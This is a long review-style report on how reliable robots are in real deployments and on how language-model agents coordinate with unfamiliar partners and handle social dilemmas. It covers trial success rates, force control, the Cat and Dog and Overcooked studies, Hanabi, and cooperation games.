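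凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. Reports of the trial also don't mention how often people stepped in. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 80%, whereas 2,400 successes in 2,500 attempts would give an estimate accurate to within a percentage point.

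It's also unclear whether 96% is the success rate for single brackets or for complete containers. If a container holds ten brackets and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, about 66% of containers will be correct. If it gets 96% of containers right, it is handling about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

The companies describe the trial as a proof of concept, and it shows that the robot can do the job on a working line. Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. At one bracket every ten seconds, a 4% failure rate means about 14 mistakes an hour, and somebody has to find and fix each one.

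### How small errors add up

Long jobs need very reliable steps. If a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time finishes a 20-step task in about 44% of runs (0.96²⁰). To finish 99% of runs, it would need to succeed at about 99.95% of steps, or fail once in 2,000 steps, which is 80 times less often than it does now.

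People don't work this accurately either. They fumble constantly, notice and try again. Suppose a robot notices a share $d$ of its failures and repeats the step each time it notices one. A step then fails for good only if the robot misses the failure, so the chance that a step eventually succeeds is

$$p_{\text{eventual}} = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,d}$$

For the 20-step job at 96% per attempt, this gives:

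| Share of failures the robot notices | Runs finished |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 99% |

Noticing half the failures helps about as much as halving their number, which would raise the result to 67%. This helps explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better on RoboDojo when it had time to retry. The last few percent are the hardest, because more retries can't fix a mistake the robot doesn't notice.

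The formula overestimates the chance of recovering from a failure because it counts each retry as a fresh attempt. A robot that fails to pick up a bracket wedged in the corner of a bin will probably fail again. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, also rule out a retry.

Robots are still mediocre at noticing failures. According to Utomo, ER 2 was right 82.4% of the time when judging from video whether a task had succeeded, the best result among the models DeepMind compared. If it caught 82% of failures, the 20-step job would succeed about 86% of the time. It did worse at judging how far a task had got, picking the correct stage out of five 57.4% of the time. A robot that wrongly detects a failure may also undo finished work.

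The timing of a correction matters too. ER 2 locates events in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. That is accurate enough for noticing that a bracket has fallen, but not for saving a cup that is starting to slip.

### Where robots work without human control

Rivière and Denain's review for Epoch AI, published in February 2026, gives a broader picture. Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and picked the robot that did each one best, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a script or have a person steering them, which excludes most industrial robots. For each task they looked at reliability, speed, cost and whether the skill carried over to new places and objects, then put it in one of five classes:

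| | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production deployment** | Picking and placing varied items | | Underwater inspection |
| **Pilot deployment** | | | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| **Validated in the lab** | Sorting packages | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom | |
| **Significant limits in the lab** | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out trash, watering plants | |
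| **Early research** | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |

Rivière and Denain think navigation is ahead mainly because small errors matter less there. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouses come next because companies can design them around the robot. Homes are difficult because they keep changing, and owners won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans.

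The survey relies on judgment and uneven evidence. Much of the evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations. Underwater robots had no official reliability figures, so Rivière and Denain inferred high reliability from years of commercial use. The ratings also predate both Gemini Robotics releases, so a few may now be too low.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new settings a bigger obstacle than speed. They argue that a robot can make up for being slower than a person by working 20 hours a day. But that is only 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift, and they say typical robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people. Their argument works better for homes, where a robot can fold laundry while everyone is out.

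### Robots with paying customers

Rivière and Denain's examples from real workplaces show how much human help the robots get:

| Robot | Job | Reported reliability | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Unloading boxes from containers | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | An employee brings it to the right place |
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and stowing warehouse items | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | A person handles the rare items it can't |
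| CATL's humanoids | Inserting connectors into battery packs | 99%, according to CATL | Unknown |
| DYNA Robotics' arms | Folding towels for businesses | 99% passed quality checks | Unknown |
| Loki Robotics' cleaners | Cleaning campuses and offices | Unknown | Remote operators handled many unusual cases |

The figures for Stretch and Vulcan come from interviews with roboticists, not from measurements. If every failure needs a person, a warehouse robot that unloads 1,000 boxes will need help ten times at 99% reliability and once at 99.9%.

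DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten customers in three months. At 99% acceptance, that means up to 2,000 rejected towels, but each towel is a separate short job, so a bad fold doesn't spoil the next one. Mistakes matter more in a long job like making dinner, where one error can spoil later steps. In a separate test, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help, at about 60% of human speed. It folded 99.4% of them correctly, leaving about five bad napkins.

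In an uncut hour-long video, Figure's humanoid sorted packages with about 95% accuracy, close to Apollo 2's 96%. It was roughly four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain rated this task as validated only in the lab, because they knew of no real-world deployment.

Loki's robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but many of the unusual cases needed teleoperation. A remote operator may be a sensible part of the service, but it makes hours worked weak evidence of how well a robot works alone. The number of times an operator takes over per hour would be a much more useful measure. The number of robots deployed doesn't help much either, since Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units, most of which have limited autonomy.

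More robots work with little supervision outdoors. Wheeled robots have delivered food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, though they occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks at remote mines. These robots mostly need to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle objects all day.

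### Why stairs, doors and contact are hard

Humanoid robots that can dance still can't handle every staircase or door. In 2026, *Quanta Magazine* asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' flagship humanoids could manage any set of stairs or doorway (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*). Hurst said "Not reliably," and Kuindersma thought the problem wasn't "totally solved".

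Both companies' robots can probably climb a particular staircase, but coping with all staircases is difficult, partly because most robot policies control positions and not forces. A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns to move the hand from one pose to the next, so if a door is heavier than expected or the hand is a few millimeters off, the robot may push far too hard or lose its grip.

Engineers have known how to control force for over 40 years. They program the arm to act as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target. Ignoring the shock absorber, the force is

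$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring, $x$ is the hand's position and $x_{\text{target}}$ is where it is trying to go. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard and its target is 5 mm behind the surface by mistake. With a stiff spring of 5,000 newtons per meter, the marker presses with 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg object, and the tip may break. With a soft spring of 100 newtons per meter, it presses with only 0.5 newtons. Kuindersma's example uses a soft spring into the board and a stiff one along it, so that the lines stay accurate.

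Choosing the right stiffness takes detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings. This approach works for a factory arm with one job, but it's hard to extend to a robot that has to open any door. Learning from recordings doesn't easily solve the problem because, according to Kuindersma, video and human demonstrations lack much of the information needed to control force.

Newer motors are one reason robots' walking has improved so much faster than their handling of objects. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed electric motors for legged robots that absorb impacts and can also serve as force sensors, because the current is a good guide to the force. Policies that learn to walk by trial and error fall over often, and Kim says conventional motors would break.

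Robots can also avoid the problem by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which is manageable if the driver creeps forward. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves slowly while it grasps car parts, though it moves fluidly when only its feet are touching anything. Moving slowly makes a robot more reliable but less useful.

The roboticists disagreed about what to do next. Russ Tedrake of MIT thinks today's hardware is already very capable, because it works well when a person steers it, and that it lacks better control. He favors collecting large amounts of data and training large models. Frank Park, a co-author of the textbook *Modern Robotics*, thinks the VLA approach is "doomed to fail" and wants models that learn force and acceleration from the start. DeepMind's results partly support Tedrake's view, since ER 2 scored 14 points higher with a person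 in control than with a VLA.

### Hands and the sense of touch

Gao and colleagues compare a robot hand turning an object with its fingers to a robot walking. A walking robot has no motor that moves its body directly, so it has to push against the ground with its feet. No motor is attached to a held screwdriver either, so the fingers have to push on it, taking turns to let go, move and grip again, much as legs take steps. A mistake in any of these contacts can make the object slip.

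Gao and colleagues report that the TeleDexter system succeeded in 75.2% of attempts at seven tasks that involved turning objects or using tools, with 15 attempts per task. It used a SharpaWave hand, the same kind that Apollo 2 used to unscrew bulbs.

The shape of the hand also matters. *PACT* (2026) compared three robot hands on ten everyday objects weighing 74 to 859 grams. The LEAP Hand let objects slip and twist, and its fingers sometimes jumped because its software switched between different ways of reaching the same fingertip position. A hand that relied on fingertip contact alone succeeded 32% of the time, and its failures came from poor contact, not the weight of the objects. Some failures therefore come from the hand itself, and a better policy can't fix them all.

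Robots need to use more than their hands to carry large objects. In *PanTact* (2026), a humanoid had to pick up a small object and then carry a bulky one in its arms. Two versions of a controller that tracked where the arms should touch the object succeeded in 85% and 80% of 20 attempts. A controller that tracked only the positions of the hands consistently failed because it did not constrain the rest of the arm, which left the object unsupported.

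It is less clear how much robots need touch sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, and Parada told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far a model could get without other sensing. But she thought that even an internet-sized collection of position data probably wouldn't be enough. Unlike people, most humanoids don't feel a bottle resisting as they open it. Kuindersma accepts that some useful tasks don't require force control but doesn't think a useful, autonomous humanoid can do without it.

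Touch would also help a robot notice its mistakes sooner, since a camera may not show a slip until the object has visibly moved. But Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, said that robots learn from mistakes far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Rao considers true dexterity a distant goal.

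Companies can often avoid the need for dexterous robot hands. Rivière and Denain found that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for an industrial job, and that the most reliable robots in their survey are purpose-built machines that do simple handling. People have much less freedom to choose the objects a robot handles at home, so better hands would be more useful there.

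## Can AI agents coordinate with partners they have never met?

A robot that could handle everything in a kitchen would still have to work around anyone else cooking there. Researchers mostly study this problem in simple games where all players have the same goal, so any failure comes from misunderstanding rather than selfishness. In 2026, language models failed at some of these games and set records at others.

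### Why practice with a copy isn't enough

Many game-playing programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. In chess, the resulting program also beats unfamiliar opponents, because their unexpected moves are usually mistakes it can exploit. But in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move usually hurts both players. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, note that agents trained this way tend to develop rigid habits, which work poorly when the players share a goal.

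The habits can be arbitrary. For example, simulated drivers that learn to keep to different sides of the road crash when they meet.

To measure this, let $J(a,b)$ be the team's average score when agent $a$ takes the first role and agent $b$ the second. The self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\mathrm{SP}(a) = J(a,a) \qquad \mathrm{XP}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(a,b) + J(b,a)\right]$$

Cross-play averages the scores from both ways of assigning the roles. An agent that scores much higher in self-play than in cross-play is relying on habits that only its copies share.

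### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a very small game of this kind. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. They share all gains and losses. Alice moves first and has four options:

- Turn on a light that Bob can see, which is free.
- Leave the light off, which is also free.
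- Remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5.
- Quit, which earns 1 and ends the game.

Bob can then quit for 0.5 or guess, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If Alice removes the wall, Bob guesses correctly and they score 10 − 5 = 5.

If they have agreed that a lit bulb means "cat", they earn 10 every time. The opposite code works equally well, and nothing in the rules favors either. If $q$ is the chance that Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it, signalling is worth on average

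$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

If Alice and Bob have no agreed code, $q$ is one half and signalling is worth 0, or 0.5 if Bob is cautious and quits. Removing the wall guarantees 5. Signalling beats that only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her code, so with a stranger she should remove the wall.

Agents that train with copies of themselves will settle on one of the two codes and earn 10. But two agents trained separately have an even chance of using the same code, so half of such pairs always guess right, half always guess wrong, and the average cross-play score is 0.

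### Training methods that avoid private codes

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) reviews several methods researchers developed for this problem before language models could attempt it.

Other-Play (2020) trains agents using a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling the game that leave its rules unchanged. In Cat and Dog, training could randomly swap the words "cat" and "dog" for one of the two players. Any code between the players would then fail half the time, so they would learn to remove the wall instead. The main limit is that somebody has to identify the symmetries beforehand, which is easy in a game with two animals but hard in a busy kitchen.

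A second approach trains an agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, includes partners saved partway through training, which stand in for less skilled players. This approach takes a lot of computing, and nobody knows how to build a set of partners that covers everything a stranger might do.

Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy, such as random play, had produced them. This stops them from reading private meanings into signals. But as Hayler and colleagues point out, it also makes agents ignore any code the two players establish during the game.

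An agent that adapted to its partner during play would avoid that problem, but such agents are hard to train. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained neural networks on records of cooperative play, hoping the networks would learn to infer an unfamiliar partner's habits from the game so far. With new partners, the networks often did worse than an agent moving at random, and they didn't improve as play went on.

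### What language models did in the game

Language models can play Cat and Dog without special training because they can read the rules. Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should maximize the score in those pairings. They tested the models as text agents, which chose each move during play, and as code agents, which wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt.

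The text agents often scored well below the safe 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognized that there was no reason to prefer either code, but then reasoned: "A guaranteed 5 is very safe. But a potential 10 is much better." It turned on the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the light naturally meant "dog" and didn't consider quitting.

Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't even use a code. They turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob couldn't tell which one it was. The much smaller Qwen3-14B played correctly, removing the wall as Alice and quitting as Bob if it saw only a signal.

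The programs had similar trouble. These are their average scores:

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **9.8** | **2.4** | **−0.5** |

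The individual figures in the middle column are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model. The average in the last column is close to 0, the score expected from guessing.

The models derived their programs' codes systematically, but in incompatible ways. Many put the animals in alphabetical order and matched "cat" with "light on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "light off" meant "cat". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

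Shared associations can help agents coordinate when there is only one obvious choice. In a small card game with a safe option worth 8, programs written by different language models independently matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and averaged 9.5 out of 10. A method like Other-Play would ignore the labels and take the safe 8. Cultural knowledge therefore helps language models in some games, but they are poor at predicting whether a partner will draw the same conclusion from it.

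The models also misjudged copies of themselves. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Leaving the wall in place would have made sense if GPT-5.2 had a consistent code, but it turned on the light for both animals.

More recent models had mixed results. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at high reasoning effort and never at low effort. Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall only 11% of the time even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. For the small GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the score from 3.2 to 0.9 because the model more often assumed that a shared code existed.

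### Agreeing on principles in advance

Agents that have never met can't agree on a code for every game, but their developers could agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles for a model to read before it plays. Under these principles, the model should avoid any plan that relies on a signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, or on roles that the players could swap.

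In Cat and Dog, this worked perfectly for text agents, with four models from different companies scoring 5 in every pairing. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games was much less reliable.

The principles hurt performance in games where the players need a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast could try out a code in early rounds and then use it, and they averaged 96 points out of 100. With the principles, they played safe in every round and earned 50. Another game has a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it for long, so one of them has to go first. Grok's failure rate there rose from 14% to 30% with the principles, because each player waited for the other. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo robotaxis stuck in much the same way at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

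The principles did little to help code agents except in Cat and Dog and one other game. Competing companies would also have to adopt the same text, although it is short and takes almost no effort to follow.

### Coding agents that revise their policies

Chirra and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Cat and Dog study, reached a much more optimistic conclusion the same month. They gave coding agents the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a policy for playing it with unknown partners. The agents could test the policy in simulation, with only copies of itself as partners, and revise it. They couldn't read the simulator's code or search the web. The finished policy was an ordinary program that played without further help from the language model.

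One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two simulated cooks share a kitchen. Each sees only part of it, and often only one can see which dish the customer wants. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six standard kitchens test three ways of sharing the information. In some, one cook can show the other what to make by starting the dish. In others, a cook can press a button that displays the recipe, at a small loss of points. In the hardest, the cooks have to work out each other's signals as they play.

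The table compares coding agents with earlier methods, which train a neural network from scratch. All the columns except the first give cross-play scores between independent runs of the same method:

| Kitchen | Self-play training, with a copy | Self-play training | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the dish, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
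| Start the dish, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Recipe button, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Work out signals, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Work out signals, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The coding agents scored nearly as well with unfamiliar partners as networks trained by self-play did with copies of themselves. The gain was largest in the kitchens where every earlier method had failed, which require cooks to work out each other's signals.

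In one program that GPT-6 Astra wrote, the cook who can see the order puts a marker on the counter and watches which ingredient the other cook adds. It reuses signals that worked, tries another if nothing happens, and starts over if the partner begins to respond differently. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the other cook takes this to mean it is making the wrong dish. Claude Fable 5.1 invented alternative partners to test one of its programs against, although the researchers hadn't suggested it.

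Programs written by different models also worked well together. Every pairing of the four main models beat the best earlier method on Overcooked V2 and on Yokai, a card game in which players peek at face-down cards and move them into groups by color. The strongest pairing was Astra with Fable.

In a nine-card version of Yokai in which the players have to remember what they saw, Fable averaged 6.9 with an independently written copy and Astra averaged 6.5. Other-Play scored 0. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, but over only 25 games, so Astra's lead over them could be chance. The game also tests memory as well as cooperation, and a program never forgets a card unless it is written to.

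### Hanabi and human conventions

The coding agents did less well at Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play the cards in order using a few hints about color or number, and the maximum score is 25. Much of the skill is working out why a partner gave one hint and not another.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 earlier language models play Hanabi, choosing each move themselves. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with over 20 for expert human players. When two different models played together, they typically scored somewhere between what each got with copies of itself, and more capable models scored higher. Agents trained by self-play often score far below that range when paired with strangers.

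Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents a written guide to one popular set, then paired them with bots that had learned from human games and with bots, written by Hanabi enthusiasts, that follow the conventions in the guide.

| | With an independent copy | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
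| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the guide | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Without the guide, Fable scored four points lower than Off-Belief Learning when each played with an independent copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write rules for updating beliefs over a long history of play, while neural networks can learn to do this from billions of moves. But the Off-Belief Learning network scored very poorly with the convention-following bot, whereas Fable with the guide did nearly as well with that bot as the bot does with its own copy (21.1).

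The last row combines the two approaches. A network was trained by self-play, but it was also rewarded for choosing the same moves as a program that Astra had written from the guide. The resulting agent kept the network's skill and learned the human conventions.

Weaker models had more trouble applying the guide. With the guide, GPT-5.5's score with the bot that follows the same conventions rose from 7.1 to about 10, but its self-play score fell from 16.8 to 11.4. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.8 to 1.5.

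### Did the models already know the games?

Language models, unlike the networks trained from scratch, may have read about these games, so Chirra and colleagues quizzed them to check. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe their difficulties, yet it beat every earlier method there. The Claude models named all six, but no model could draw any of the kitchens exactly.

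A model might still use knowledge that it can't recite, so the researchers' two new kitchens provide better evidence. In cross-play there, Astra scored 66 and 77 and Fable scored 64 and 75, while agents trained through self-play scored 31 and 36. Memorized kitchens therefore can't explain most of the advantage. General knowledge about cooperation probably explains some of it, but people also rely on such knowledge when they work with strangers.

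This result bears on the argument that AI systems need social life. The coding agents never practiced with another agent, yet general improvements in language models were enough for them to beat methods designed for cooperation. We would expect this if models can learn much of the skill of cooperating from text. The agents still need to be tested with people.

### Why two studies from the same month disagree

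Hayler and colleagues mostly tested older models. Chirra and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write policies in a single attempt, as the code agents in the Cat and Dog study had done. Its policies beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten settings. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna did poorly in most settings, even when it could revise its work.

Across three models and ten settings, revised policies scored higher in cross-play than single attempts in 25 of 30 comparisons. In one kitchen, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 88 to 174 with revision.

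The games also differ in how much the players can learn about each other. Bob gets one signal and one guess, so he can't learn how Alice plays before he guesses. In Overcooked V2, a cook can watch its partner for hundreds of steps and correct a misunderstanding. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, rarely made the safe choice in Cat and Dog, but as a coding agent it scored 155 and 202 in the two kitchens where the cooks have to work out each other's signals. A newer model can therefore still make the older mistake when it has only one chance. Testing the newest coding agents on Cat and Dog would help to separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

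The kind of partner used in testing matters most when judging what the results imply about people. Most of the headline scores in the coding-agent study come from pairing separate runs of one model. Because those runs had the same training, they may share habits that other partners lack. Gemini 3 Pro's programs for Cat and Dog scored a perfect 10 with one another but −1.6 with other models' programs.

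Chirra and colleagues reworded the instructions for each run and also paired different models, which makes the partners less alike. But today's leading models are trained on much of the same text and may write similar programs. People are slower, forget things and change their minds halfway through. The study's closest substitute for human partners is a set of Hanabi bots trained on human games. Astra scored 17.0 with these bots and 19.4 with independent copies of itself. Chirra and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence that the agents would work safely or well with people.

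### Playing with people

Li, Shi and colleagues tested agents with 119 people in a faster version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. Their agent isn't a language model. It learned from recordings of simulated cooks, which software sorted into a small number of types, and then practiced with each type. During a game, it predicts what each type would do next, compares the predictions with what the partner does, and plays as it would with the type that fits best. It gives recent behavior extra weight so it can follow a partner who changes strategy.

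Each participant played three four-minute rounds, one with the adaptive agent and one with each of two others. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive agent than with either of the others. People also trusted it more and found the teamwork smoother than with the simpler of the other two agents, which had trained with a varied set of partners but didn't try to identify the person's type. The adaptive agent had learned nothing from human play, so simulated partners can be varied enough to prepare an agent for real ones, at least in this game.

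The researchers had to slow the agents down to match people, who take three or four actions a second in a game designed for ten. The agent can adapt only to strategies fairly similar to those it trained on. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, it did worse with simulated partners than the simpler agent did. The study compared the three agents only with one another, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with a human partner.

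### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

Researchers usually test theory of mind with questions, such as where a person will look for a toy that somebody has moved. An agent can answer these correctly and still be a bad partner if it doesn't act on the answers. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured the difference between answering correctly and acting on the answer in Overcooked, where a language model chose tasks, such as chopping or washing up, while its simulated partners often changed jobs.

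In an open kitchen, the language-model agent identified its partner's current task correctly 78% of the time. In 41% of its decisions, however, it identified the task correctly but did something that didn't fit, such as the same job as its partner. This was usually because it was still following a plan made before the partner switched tasks.

Goel and colleagues added a small program that tracks the partner and interrupts the model's plan when necessary. It estimates the probability of each task from the partner's movements:

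$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{moves}) \propto P(\text{task}) \times P(\text{moves} \mid \text{task})$$

Suppose the program assigns an 80% probability to the partner washing up and 20% to chopping. The partner then heads for the chopping board, a move with a probability of 0.1 for someone washing up and 0.7 for someone chopping. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.08 for washing up and 0.14 for chopping, so chopping is now more likely, at 64%. The move was also unlikely under the old estimate, so the program prompts the language model to make a new plan.

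With this addition, the agent was no better at identifying the partner's task (79%), but its rate of ill-fitting decisions fell from 41% to 20%. After the partner did something unexpected, the agent switched to a suitable task within three steps 66% of the time, up from 39%. With one group of partners, it needed about two interruptions per game, while replanning every ten steps took 43 and scored about the same.

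The improvement was small in the kitchen where the cooks depend on each other completely, and agents trained specifically for Overcooked still scored higher in most settings. Goel and colleagues also used old language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the newer one made little difference.

A coding agent may avoid some of this problem because it can write its response to a partner's change of plan into the program. GPT-6 Astra's cook, for example, reconsiders its dish without a reminder when the signal changes. But this works only for changes the agent anticipated before the game began.

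## Do AI agents cooperate when their interests conflict?

Two cooks who share every point have no reason to let each other down, but two fishing crews that share a lake do. The standard example of such a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, meaning to refuse to cooperate. These are the points in one common version:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
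|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 2, partner 2 | You 0, partner 3 |
| **You defect** | You 3, partner 0 | You 1, partner 1 |

When a player does better by defecting whatever its partner does, it needs some other reason to cooperate. Reciprocity provides one if the players will meet again, because each can punish a defection later. Otherwise they need a binding promise or someone to enforce the rules.

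How much reciprocity helps depends on how likely another round is. Suppose there is always a chance $\delta$ of one more round, and your partner cooperates until you defect and then never does again. Cooperating every time earns 2 points a round, and defecting earns 3 points once and 1 point a round after that, so cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

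With an 80% chance of another round, cooperation earns 10 points on average and defection 7.

### What gets self-interested models to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas and told each model to maximize its own points. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the games involved paying into a common pot, trusting another player with an investment, and setting prices that a rival could undercut.

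When the models played once with no extra rules, all the recent ones defected nearly every time. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, partly because it sometimes picked moves at random to "stay unpredictable". Given their instructions, the recent models were right to defect. It is more informative to see whether they cooperate once the rules make it worthwhile, and the researchers tried four ways of doing that:

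- Repetition: the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners each round and see how those partners have behaved. In one version they also see how their partners' earlier partners behaved.
- Mediation: a player can let a third party with a published plan choose its move. The plan might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.
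- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their moves. In the table above, if a defector had to pay a cooperating partner 2 points, cooperating would earn 2 and defecting 1, whatever the partner did.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table gives the average gain over universal defection, as a share of the gain from full cooperation:

| | Six models in equal numbers | After users switch to higher-earning models |
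|---|---|---|
| No extra rules | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without extra rules, competition eliminated the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminated the models that handled those rules badly. GPT-4o earned the least under all three, so newer models were better at finding the cooperative solution, even though they defected more without the rules. Most of the models' explanations for cooperating cited self-interest, according to another model that read them.

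In theory, reputation should help agents cooperate, but these models used it poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more when kindness passed from one stranger to another than when it was returned directly.

Contracts also need somebody to enforce the payments, and mediation needs a mediator that both sides trust. Real agents may not have either, and points are easier to transfer than most things people value. Repetition needs no enforcer or mediator, so its 99% after selection is the more encouraging result.

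### Paying to prevent a disaster

Many real dilemmas involve a larger group and an uncertain loss. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed to study how groups deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses it all with probability $p$.

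A fair share of the target is 120/6 = 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps all 40 units with probability $1-p$, or $40(1-p)$ on average. Paying the fair share is therefore better for the group when

$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At a 10% risk of disaster, paying nothing leaves 36 units on average, so the group should accept the risk. At a 90% risk it leaves only 4, so the group should pay. Individual players still have a reason to pay less than the others, because they end up with more, unless disaster is certain and everyone loses everything.

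The researchers tested five fairly cheap models of the kind that companies might use to run many agents. Six copies of one model played together, ten times at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%:

| | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff (best possible 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
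| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the models paid about the same at a 10% risk as at 90%, and Grok overpaid at nearly all risk levels. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to the risk, reaching the target in half their games at 90% and in none at 10%. Gemini did better than the human groups at high risk because it always reached the target, but at 10% its players kept 20 units when paying nothing would have left them with 36 on average.

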